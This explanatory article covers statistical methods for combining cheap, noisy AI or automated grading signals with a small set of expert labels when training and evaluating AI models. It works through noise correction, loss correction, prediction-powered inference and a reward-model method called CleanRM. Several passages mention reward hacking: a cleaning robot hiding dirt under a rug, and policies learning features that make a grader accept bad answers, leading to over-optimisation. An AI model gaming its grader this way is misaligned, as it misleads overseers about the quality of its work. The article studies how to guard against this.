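# Learning from cheap noisy reward signals and sparse expert judgements

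## Many cheap signals and a few expert labels

Developers of AI systems use judgements of quality in training, to decide which outputs a model should produce more often, and in evaluation, to measure how good the model has become. Both require many judgements, and the best judges, such as physicians for medical answers or senior engineers for software, are slow and expensive. Developers therefore rely on sources that can judge in bulk, such as programs that run tests, other AI models acting as judges, or crowd workers. A judgement from such a source is a *cheap signal*, which costs little but is wrong more often than a careful specialist would be. An *expert label* is a costly, high-quality human judgement of a single case. Researchers in statistics and machine learning have developed several ways to combine many cheap signals with a few expert labels, so that the experts' accuracy extends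 to cases no expert has seen.

Training can require far more expert grades than people have time to give. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare work by AI models with work by human specialists. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the team collected nine for each of 220 tasks. That is 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Training directly on expert grades used on the order of 100,000 graded outputs, with a stronger AI model standing in for the human expert. At an hour each, grading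 that many would take one person about fifty years of full-time work.

The shortage of expert labels depends on how long each judgement takes. Jan Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, recalled that an earlier effort with models the size of GPT-3 needed about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, few enough for people to label every episode. Making 300,000 judgements would take two and a half working years at a minute each, or 150 working years at an hour each.

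### How judgements train a model

The model usually learns from the judgements through a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict how good an output is. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes it, the reward model learns what to achieve, and the system in training learns how to achieve it.

People, or a cheap signal in their place, first judge a sample of outputs. They may give each output a score, in which case the reward model learns to predict the score, usually by minimising the squared difference between prediction and score. Alternatively, they see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. Such a *preference pair* avoids the question of whether an answer deserves 70 points or 80. To learn from pairs, developers commonly assume that the chance of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards,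 r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability that A is chosen is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and 0.88 when A's reward is 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so the rewards have no natural zero, and adding 5 to all of them changes no prediction.

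Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards to change the *policy*, the model being trained. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the policy writes several outputs for one request. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four answers receive the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the second answer was wrong and its reward a mistake, the update still pushes the policy towards it as hard as towards the first.

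The reward can come from a reward model or, as is often the case in mathematics and programming, from a *verifier*, an automated checker that marks an output right or wrong. Whichever the source, the reward that training optimises is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for the experts' judgement. If training optimises the proxy reward too far, that reward can rise while the experts' opinion of the outputs falls. This stage is known as *over-optimisation*.

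### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are good. An automated grader marks N = 10,000 answers as good or bad. The grader also marks another n = 200 answers, sampled at random from the same source, and an expert labels them. These 200 answers are the *expert set*. Half of all answers are good, but the developer does not know this. Assume for now that the expert makes no mistakes.

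The grader does make errors. Its *false-positive rate*, u, is the share of bad answers it accepts, here 0.20. Its *false-negative rate*, v, is the share of good answers it rejects, here 0.10. Real graders can do better or worse. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report one AI verifier with a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, and a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also describes a tendency for AI judges to be too generous and rule-based checkers too strict. There are exceptions, such as one reward model in the survey that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

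On average, the 10,000 answers divide as follows:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Bad answers | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| All answers | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 |

The grader therefore reports that 55% of the answers are good. If π stands for the true share of good answers, the calculation is

reported share = π(1 − v) + (1 − π)u = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

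This estimate has two kinds of error. The first is due to *variance*, since another 10,000 answers would by chance give a slightly different percentage. The standard error measures the typical size of these fluctuations, here √(0.55 × 0.45 / 10,000), or about 0.005, and it shrinks as the grader marks more answers. The second is *bias*, the gap of 0.05 between the estimated 55% and the true 50%. Accepted bad answers add 0.10 to the reported share and rejected good answers subtract 0.05, and marking more answers does not remove the difference. A developer who looked only at the standard error would put the true share between 54% and 56% with 95% confidence, when it is ten standard errors below the estimate.

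An estimate from the 200 expert labels alone has no bias, but its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.035, seven times that of the grader's estimate. Statisticians compare such estimates by mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error. For the grader this is 0.05² + 0.005², or about 0.002525. For n expert labels it is 0.25 / n. The two are equal when n = 0.25 / 0.002525, or about 99.

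Ten thousand cheap labels are thus worth about 99 expert labels. A million would cut the standard error to 0.0005 but would still be worth only about 100 expert labels. No number of cheap labels can be worth more than that, because adding labels doesn't reduce the squared bias of 0.0025. In this example, the bias exceeds the chance error once the grader has marked about 100 answers.

The expert set is the better source of the two, but it still leaves the developer with an interval from about 43% to 57%. The developer can do better by using the 200 cases that both the grader and the expert marked, because they show how the grader errs. From these cases the developer can estimate u and v and correct for them, or estimate the average gap between grader and expert and subtract it from the grader's figure.

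Biases in practice can be far larger than 0.05. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven AI graders with human teaching assistants on student projects marked out of 100. On 56 projects, Claude Opus 5.5's marks averaged 41 points below the assistants' marks, but the correlation between the two was 0.74, so the grader and the assistants tended to favour the same projects. GPT-6 Sol's average error and average absolute error were both 48.1 points, so it must have marked practically every project too low. The AI graders had no report on how the students' code ran and used a slightly different rubric, which may explain part of the gap. Marking thousands more projects in the same way would measure the gap more precisely but would not reduce it.

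The importance of such a gap depends on how the marks are used. If a grader takes 41 points off every output, this does no harm in a training method that subtracts the group mean, because the 41 points cancel, but it would badly mislead anyone who read the marks as a measure of quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest bias of the seven, at −6.3 points, but also the weakest correlation with the assistants, at 0.46, so it ordered the projects least accurately despite having the most accurate average mark.

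### Uniform and case-dependent noise

The worked example gives the grader's error rates but doesn't specify which answers it gets wrong. If the error rates depend only on whether an answer is truly good or bad, the noise is *uniform*. Researchers create uniform noise on purpose to study it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small language model on 10,239 Python programming problems with a simulated checker. The simulation used the true verdict on each program, accepting correct programs with one fixed probability and incorrect programs with another. A program's length, its style and the problem it addressed did not affect the errors.

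Noise is *case-dependent* if the error rates vary with the content of the case. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that compares answers as strings and may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". They also cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A checker of this kind rejects the same correct answer every time, so averaging repeated runs doesn't remove the error.

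In the worked example, suppose that a tenth of the good answers are decimals, and that the grader rejects all of these and accepts every other good answer. Then v is 0.10 and the reported share is 55%, the same as under uniform noise. Now suppose that a new version of the model writes half of its good answers as decimals, while the true share of good answers stays at 50%. Under uniform noise, the reported share would stay at 55%. Under case-dependent noise, v rises to 0.50 and the reported share falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 35%, although the answers are no worse. A value of v estimated from expert labels collected before the change would no longer be correct.

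Training routinely causes changes like this because it alters what the model writes. A policy may harmlessly learn to avoid decimals if they go unrewarded, but it can also learn to produce whatever feature makes a grader accept bad answers. Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors that depend on a property of the response, which a policy can learn to trigger, from random errors, which it cannot. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested four noise structures in training models to write code. They found that training could work well with imperfect verifiers, but that overall error rates alone do not describe what a policy learns from. The two measured numbers, u and v, are therefore enough for the simplest corrections only while the noise is close to uniform or the mix of cases stays the same.

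### Origins in alignment research

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that should maximise how happy its user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office in detail. Because nobody has time for such an inspection after every training run, the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These checks don't quite track what the user cares about, since a robot can pass by hiding a mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining "limited calls to the true objective function with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy".

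*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a framework called *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes, although its performance on all of them counts. In one version these episodes are a random subset, and in another the agent chooses which ones to ask about. An agent can ignore the episodes without a reward, but then it learns very slowly, so the challenge is to learn from them too. A cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. It must also learn when these predictions fail. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had developed the idea in informal posts on semi-supervised learning from side information, meaning observations that help to predict the reward but are not the reward itself, and the paper credits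 an informal essay of this kind as a main source.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (July 2024), Buck Shlegeris objected that discussions of overseeing powerful AI dwelt on actions that no human could understand. He thought the more central case was a system whose actions a person could each understand after a long investigation, but which takes too many actions for people to investigate them all. Overseers must then decide how much effort to spend per action, which determines how subtle a flaw they can detect. With 1,000 hours of expert time and 100,000 outputs, for example, an expert can spend 36 seconds on every output, or an hour on each of 1,000 outputs and none on the rest. Shlegeris suggested that reviewing fewer outputs more thoroughly may turn out to be better if larger models learn from fewer examples. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality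 for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) took their definition of the problem from Amodei and colleagues and its quantitative interpretation from Shlegeris, and studied how to divide a labelling budget between cheap labels and good ones.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, separates two obstacles to overseeing AI systems. Frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. Methods that combine cheap signals with expert labels address only the expense. They assume that an expert can judge individual cases, but not enough of them. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* finds this situation in medicine, education and law.

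The assumption holds to varying degrees. Even in GDPval, pairs of experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with an expert on 66%, so expert labels also contain errors. Shlegeris conceded that for a sufficiently subtle action, an investigation too expensive for the whole project is no different from an impossible one. He expected such actions to be rare among the first very powerful systems, which he thought would not be much smarter than people. If he is wrong, a small set of expert labels offers little protection. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that human feedback will typically have unknown biases when systems are too advanced for people to oversee well. An expert label with an unknown bias cannot reveal the bias of a cheap signal.

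## Estimating how often the cheap signal errs and correcting for it

A developer who knows a grader's error rates can work back from its verdicts to the truth, at least on average. The calculation treats the grader as a noisy channel, a term from communication engineering for a line that sometimes garbles what passes through it. The true label of an answer, 1 for good and 0 for bad, goes in. A 1 comes out as a 0 with probability v, and a 0 comes out as a 1 with probability u. In the worked example, with u = 0.20, v = 0.10 and half of the answers good, the grader reported a share of 0.55. Solving the same equation for the true share π gives

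π = (reported share − u) / (1 − u − v) = (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.50

Subtracting u removes the acceptances that would occur even if every answer were bad. Dividing by 0.70 rescales the rest, because the reported share can range only from 0.20, when all answers are bad, to 0.90, when all are good.

The developer has to estimate u and v from the expert set. Suppose that 100 of the 200 expert-labelled answers are good and 100 are bad, and that the grader rejects 10 of the good ones and accepts 20 of the bad ones. The estimate of v is then 0.10, with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, and the estimate of u is 0.20, with a standard error of √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04. These errors carry over into the corrected share, whose standard error is about 0.036, no better than the 0.035 from the 200 expert labels alone. The correction uses the expert set only to estimate the error rates,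 not to estimate the share of good answers directly.

The rates become more useful when the developer reuses them. If the same grader reports 62% for 10,000 answers from a new version of the model, the corrected share is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60, an improvement of 10 percentage points. The standard error of this improvement is only about 1.2 points, because an error in u shifts both corrected shares by nearly the same amount. If experts instead judged 200 new cases from each version, the standard error would be about 5 points. Reusing the rates depends on u and v being the same for both versions, and case-dependent noise can make them differ.

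### Correcting the training loss

A reward model learns from individual labels, so training needs a correction for each label. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from its label. Write ℓ(1) for the loss on an answer if its label is 1, and ℓ(0) for the loss if its label is 0. The aim is to find two corrected losses, c(1) for answers the grader accepts and c(0) for answers it rejects, that equal the loss on the true label on average. The grader accepts a good answer with probability 1 − v and a bad one with probability u, so the two conditions are

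(1 − v) c(1) + v c(0) = ℓ(1) for a good answer

u c(1) + (1 − u) c(0) = ℓ(0) for a bad answer

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − u and the second by v, and then subtracting, eliminates c(0). The same procedure eliminates c(1), and the solution is

c(1) = [(1 − u) ℓ(1) − v ℓ(0)] / (1 − u − v)

c(0) = [(1 − v) ℓ(0) − u ℓ(1)] / (1 − u − v)

This correction appears in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues. For u = 0.20 and v = 0.10 the weights are

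| Grader's verdict | Weight on ℓ(1) | Weight on ℓ(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts (1) | 1.143 | −0.143 |
| Rejects (0) | −0.286 | 1.286 |

For a good answer, the average weight on ℓ(1) is 0.9 × 1.143 − 0.1 × 0.286 = 1, and the average weight on ℓ(0) is −0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 1.286 = 0, so the expected corrected loss is ℓ(1), the loss on the clean label. For a bad answer, replacing the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.2 and 0.8 gives ℓ(0).

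Suppose the reward model predicts 0.8 for a good answer and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the label. Then ℓ(1) is 0.04 and ℓ(0) is 0.64. The corrected loss is −0.046 if the grader accepts the answer and 0.811 if it rejects it. The grader accepts a good answer with probability 0.9, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.046) + 0.1 × 0.811 = 0.04, which matches the loss under the correct label, ℓ(1). Without the correction, the average would be 0.10. A single corrected loss can be negative, and only the average over many cases is meaningful.

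A reward model trained without the correction learns to predict the grader's verdict. If an answer has probability p of being good, the grader accepts it with probability 0.20 + 0.70p. This probability rises with p, so uniform noise compresses the scores without changing their order. The compression still matters when a developer applies a cut-off. Natarajan and colleagues show that a classifier trained on such labels uses the wrong threshold. In the worked example, it would accept any answer with more than a 43% chance of being good, because at that point the grader's acceptance probability reaches 0.50. The developer can either correct the loss or raise the cut-off on the uncorrected prediction to 0.55.

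Case-dependent noise can also change how answers rank. For example, an answer may be good with probability 0.8 but belong to a kind for which the grader rejects half of the good answers and accepts no bad ones. The grader then accepts it with probability 0.40. It accepts an ordinary answer more often, with probability 0.55, even though that answer is good with probability only 0.5. A reward model trained on these verdicts would rank the worse answer higher, and no correction that uses the same pair of error rates for every answer could reverse this.

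### The cost in variance

The correction removes bias but increases variance. Dividing by 1 − u − v magnifies chance fluctuations in the reported share and gives the corrected loss larger positive and negative weights. The following table assumes that u and v are equal and known exactly.

| u + v | Multiplier on the standard error | Cheap labels needed for the same precision | Weights on ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) for an accepted answer |
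|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 2 times as many | 1.21 and −0.21 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 times as many | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 25 times as many | 3 and −2 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 100 times as many | 5.5 and −4.5 |

The two error rates of the AI verifier for mathematics described earlier add up to about 0.50, which is close to the second row. When u + v equals 1, the grader accepts good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Natarajan and colleagues proved a bound on the extra loss of a model trained this way, and the part of the bound that depends on the model's flexibility grows in proportion to 1/(1 − u − v).

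An unbiased correction does not always give the most accurate classifier. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) simulated 1,000 training cases with 40% of the labels flipped in one class and 30% in the other. A correction with tuned parameters classified new cases more accurately than the unbiased correction, because accepting some bias reduced the variance. Natarajan and colleagues assumed known error rates in their theory, but in their experiments they also chose the values by cross-validation, trying several and keeping those that worked best on held-out data. Their methods exceeded 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted.

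### Why cheap labels alone do not reveal the rates

A reported share of 55% is compatible with many combinations of true share and error rates. If the grader is perfect, 55% of the answers are good. If it has the error rates from the worked example, 50% are good, and if u = 0.20 and v = 0.30, 70% are good. By collecting more verdicts, the developer could estimate the reported share more precisely but still could not choose between these explanations.

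The content of the answers provides more evidence, since a classifier can learn which answers the grader tends to accept. But *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that many sets of error rates fit the same noisy data unless each class contains some cases whose label is practically certain. Such cases reveal the rates because the grader accepts an answer that is certainly good with probability 1 − v and one that is certainly bad with probability u. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) therefore estimates u as the lowest predicted probability of acceptance and v as the lowest predicted probability of rejection. In the worked example, the predicted probability of acceptance would range from 0.20 to 0.90, which gives u = 0.20 and v = 0.10.

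The estimate is wrong if no answer is certain to be good. Suppose the best answers have only a 90% chance of being good. The highest predicted acceptance is then 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.83, and the developer would estimate v as 0.17 instead of 0.10. The developer could not detect this mistake from the cheap labels alone. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) argues that uniform noise with unknown rates can make the best possible classifier impossible to learn from noisy labels.

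When noise depends on the case, every case has its own pair of error rates, so estimating them requires even stronger assumptions. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), earlier methods assumed that the error rates were bounded, that errors depend on the parts that make up a case, or that some information about the rates was already available. Another option is to collect several cheap labels for each case. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify a case's error rates.

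If the noise is uniform, an expert-labelled set avoids most of these assumptions, because the developer can count the grader's errors directly. The set mainly needs enough good answers and enough bad ones. If only 10 of the 200 answers were good, the standard error of v would be about 0.095, almost as large as v itself.

### From known to estimated error rates

Later researchers extended loss correction to neural networks and to problems with more than two classes. They replaced the two error rates with a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each noisy label for each true label. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) compares two ways of using it. *Backward correction* extends the corrected loss derived above to many classes. *Forward correction* keeps the original loss but uses the matrix to convert the model's prediction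 of the true label into a prediction of the noisy one. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of being good, forward correction turns this into a 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% chance that the grader accepts it, and training fits the 76% to the grader's verdicts. This avoids negative weights, and with unlimited data both corrections lead to the same best model. Backward correction has the stronger guarantee, because its expected loss equals the expected loss on true labels for every model, not only for the best one.

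Forward correction usually did better in their experiments, but both methods depended heavily on how accurately the error rates were estimated. One test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 60% of the labels flipped to a similar class. Without correction, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 17.1%. Forward correction with the true rates restored it to 68.4%. With rates estimated from the noisy labels alone, accuracy was 15.9%, slightly worse than no correction.

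Patrini and colleagues also tested forward correction on a million clothing images with real labelling errors, estimating the error rates from 50,000 images that had both clean and noisy labels. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. A model trained on the 50,000 clean labels alone reached 75.2%, and one trained first with forward correction and then on the clean labels reached 80.4%. On these images, the clean labels were much more useful as training data than for estimating error rates.

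Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, designed a method called *Gold Loss Correction* for developers who have a small set of trusted labels. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the noisy data to predict the noisy label of any case.
2. Apply this classifier to the trusted cases and average its predicted probabilities separately for each true class. The averages estimate the transition matrix.
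3. Train a new model, using forward correction on the noisy cases and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

The classifier in the first step is useful when the trusted cases have no noisy labels. If it correctly predicts a 90% chance of acceptance for every good answer, averaging its probabilities gives v = 0.10. Counting only its most likely verdict would record an acceptance every time and wrongly give v = 0. Hendrycks and colleagues found this kind of bias when they built the matrix from the classifier's most likely labels. Their estimate, which averages the probabilities instead, assumes that a case's true label gives no information about its noisy label beyond what the case's content already gives. This holds whenever the content determines the true label.

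Gold Loss Correction worked well on simulated uniform noise. It was tested on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs with ten classes, where labels were flipped to one other class at eleven strengths from 0 to 100%. Even labels that are always wrong are informative if they are wrong in a consistent way. With 5% of the data trusted, the average error across these strengths was about 7%, compared with 53% without correction and 40% for training on the trusted data alone.

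The gain was smaller when the noisy labels came from a weak classifier that was right only 40% of the time and whose errors depended on the image. With 5% trusted data, the correction reduced the error from 27.1% to 21.9%, and with 1%, only from 28.3% to 26.9%. The two experiments used different measures, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a weak classifier resembles an AI judge more closely than random flips do, and a single matrix describes its errors less well than it describes random flips.

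### Separate error rates for each case

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., October 2026) proposes a correction for reward models that lets u and v vary from case to case. It argues that a response that breaks an explicit instruction is easy to judge, whereas raters may disagree about one that offers practical help with little sympathy. The method first estimates u and v for each case, then trains the reward model with the corrected loss.

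A neural network reads a request and a response and predicts two numbers, u(x) and v(x), for that case. The method uses these to convert the cheap label r, which is 1 or 0, into a *recovered label*:

recovered label = (r − u(x)) / (1 − u(x) − v(x))

This applies the formula for the true share to a single case. With u = v = 0.02, an acceptance becomes 1.02, so the correction barely changes it. With u = v = 0.30, an acceptance becomes 1.75 and a rejection becomes −0.75. Neither number means much alone, but the average of these values over many similar cases estimates the share of good responses.

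The network learns its predictions by comparing the recovered labels with the expert set using *optimal transport*, which matches two collections of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Each point combines a case's content with its label, which is the recovered label for cheap-labelled cases and the expert label for expert-labelled ones. Two points are further apart if their contents or labels differ. After finding the best matching, the method adjusts u(x) and v(x) to reduce the total distance, then repeats both steps. If it matched on labels alone, the recovered labels could reproduce the overall share of good responses while being wrong about every kind of response.

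Suppose experts approve 80% of responses of some kind and the grader accepts 40% of them. With u = 0 and v = 0.50, acceptances become 2 and rejections 0, so the recovered labels average 0.80, matching the experts. But u = 0.10 and v = 0.525 also give an average of 0.80. In CleanRM, the expert cases have no grader labels, so the method cannot count the grader's errors on them. The proof that it can find both rates assumes that every neighbourhood of similar cases contains good and bad responses, and that the matching aligns the recovered labels with the good and the bad responses separately. A developer who can run the grader on the expert cases has more direct evidence about the two rates.

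Finally, the reward model is trained on the cheap labels with the corrected losses c(1) and c(0), which use each case's estimated error rates. Pan and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the estimated rates are correct.

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses with human ratings of helpfulness. UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 requests, scored by GPT-4 in place of a human expert. PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues with ratings of how severe any harm is. The researchers converted each rating to good or bad and kept 5% of the training data as the expert set, which for HelpSteer is fewer than 2,000 cases. They then flipped labels in the remaining 95%. To make the noise vary by case, they trained a model on the clean labels and based each response's chance of a flip on the model's prediction.

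The results below are R-squared values on clean test labels. An R-squared of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that. Among the rival methods, SelectiveRM was the best that used no expert labels, and TrainRef was the best that used them.

| Method | Uses expert labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
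| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold Loss Correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest R-squared on all three datasets, though its lead over TrainRef on UltraFeedback was only 0.013. When the reward model was built on each of four newer language models, CleanRM led TrainRef on PKU-SafeRLHF by between 0.010 and 0.017. CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any dataset. On HelpSteer its error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for NDX, which uses no expert labels.

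Pan and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that methods with clean labels generally outperform those without. Four methods without expert labels, including SelectiveRM and NDX, had a higher R-squared on every dataset than Gold Loss Correction and two later loss corrections that had expert labels. A good model of how the errors vary seems to have helped more here than a small expert set combined with a poor model of the errors. The comparison also lacks a reward model trained on the expert labels alone, a baseline that Hendrycks and colleagues included. All the methods started from an existing reward model, so a couple of thousand expert labels might have worked fairly well without any cheap ones.

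The researchers also removed parts of CleanRM to see how much each contributed. Replacing the case-level rates with a single rate for both kinds of error reduced R-squared to 0.100, 0.423 and 0.689 on the three datasets, close to the results of Gold Loss Correction. This change removed both the difference between u and v and the variation between cases, so it does not show the effect of the variation alone. Keeping the case-level rates but using forward correction gave 0.232, 0.444 and 0.735. Patrini and colleagues had found forward correction better overall, but its clearest advantage was on image problems with many classes. On their one two-class problem, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the two corrections performed about equally well.

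On UltraFeedback, adding expert labels helped until the improvement levelled off at about 60% of the expert set, or 3% of the training data. With only a fifth of the expert set and the heaviest noise in that test, R-squared stayed above 0.47.

To test whether better reward models lead to better policies, Pan and colleagues used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models by reinforcement learning. They then measured what share of the language models' responses to harmful requests was safe, using an AI model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, as the judge.

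| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B, TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, no correction | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, TrainRef | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

CleanRM scored highest in all six comparisons. However, the judge counted refusals as safe and these three tests did not measure helpfulness, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 1. Training lasted only 20 updates, partly to avoid over-optimisation, so the results give little indication of how well the reward model would work with longer training.

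The simulated noise is a more serious limitation. The chance of a flip depended on a reward model's prediction, and CleanRM estimates that chance with a similar network, so the simulation probably suits the method. Real graders can err for reasons that a network like this may miss, such as the format of a correct answer. The experiments also covered only feedback on single responses. Many reward models learn from preference pairs, where the chance of an error depends on two responses, and Pan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

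## Subtracting the cheap signal's bias with a small expert set

In the worked example, correcting the grader's 55% for its error rates gave an estimate no more precise than the 200 expert labels alone. The same labels achieve more in a simpler correction, which subtracts the grader's average error without modelling how the errors arise. The developer averages the grader's verdicts over the N = 10,000 cases, then adds the average gap between expert and grader on the expert set:

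estimate = average verdict on the N cases + average of (expert label − verdict) on the n expert cases

If the grader accepts 110 of the 200 expert-labelled answers and the expert approves 100, the average gap is −0.05 and the estimate is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics, and they extended the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients.

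The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is. Over many repetitions, the first term averages to the grader's acceptance rate, and the second averages to the true share of good answers minus that rate. Adding them cancels the acceptance rate and leaves the true share. If the grader accepted everything, the first term would be 1 and the second about −0.50, so the estimate would be about 0.50. This holds whether the noise is uniform or depends on the case.

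The correction requires the expert cases to be a random sample from the same source as the other cases, unless the developer reweights them, as a later section explains. The grader must also be independent of the expert labels. If a developer tries twenty prompts for an AI judge and keeps the one that agrees best with the 200 expert labels, the gap between the judge and the experts will tend to look smaller on those 200 cases than it is elsewhere. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) address the case where the expert labels must also train the predictor. Their method trains it several times, each time leaving out part of the expert set, and measures the gap on the part left out. They found this consistently more powerful than reserving some expert labels only for training.

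The squared standard error of the estimate has two parts:

(variance of expert label − verdict) / n + (variance of verdict) / N = 0.1475 / 200 + 0.2475 / 10,000

This gives a standard error of 0.028, compared with 0.035 for the expert labels alone. The error is smaller because the expert and grader disagree on only 15% of answers, so the gap between their labels is usually zero and varies less than the expert labels, whose variance is 0.25.

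### Choosing the weight on the cheap signal

A poor grader can make the estimate less precise. If the verdicts were coin flips, the gap would have a variance of 0.50 and the standard error would be 0.050, worse than ignoring the grader. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adapts the method to the quality of the predictions. The tuned estimate has a weight, λ:

estimate = expert average + λ × (grader's average on the N cases − grader's average on the expert set)

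With λ = 0 this is the expert average alone, and with λ = 1 it is the estimate above. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. This difference is a *control variate*, a quantity with a known mean that helps cancel chance errors.

Suppose the grader accepts 117 of the 200 expert cases (58.5%) and the expert approves 105 (52.5%). The grader accepts only 55% of the 10,000 cases, so the expert set probably contains slightly too many good answers. Setting λ = 1 subtracts the whole 3.5-point excess from the expert's 52.5% and gives 49.0%. But some of that excess probably comes from the grader's chance errors. An accepted answer is good with probability 4,500 / 5,500 = 0.82 and a rejected one with probability 500 / 4,500 = 0.11, so each excess acceptance means, on average, only 0.71 excess good answers.

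Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as

λ = covariance of expert label and verdict / [(1 + n/N) × variance of verdict]

In the example this is 0.175 / (1.02 × 0.2475), or about 0.69. It is slightly below 0.71 because the average over 10,000 verdicts also fluctuates. For the unlucky sample above, the tuned estimate is 50.1%.

| Estimate | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision |
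|---|---|---|
| Expert set alone (λ = 0) | 0.035 | 200 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 0.028 | 328 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.69) | 0.025 | 389 |
| Tuned correction, unlimited cheap labels | 0.025 | 396 |

The 10,000 verdicts save the developer from collecting another 189 expert labels. Unlimited verdicts would save only seven more.

In practice, λ must also be estimated from the data. *PPI++* claims that its intervals always improve on those from expert labels alone, but this can fail when samples are small. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Mani and colleagues that the tuned estimate can be worse than one from expert labels alone unless the correlation between cheap and expert labels exceeds a threshold that depends on n.

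### The factor-of-two limit

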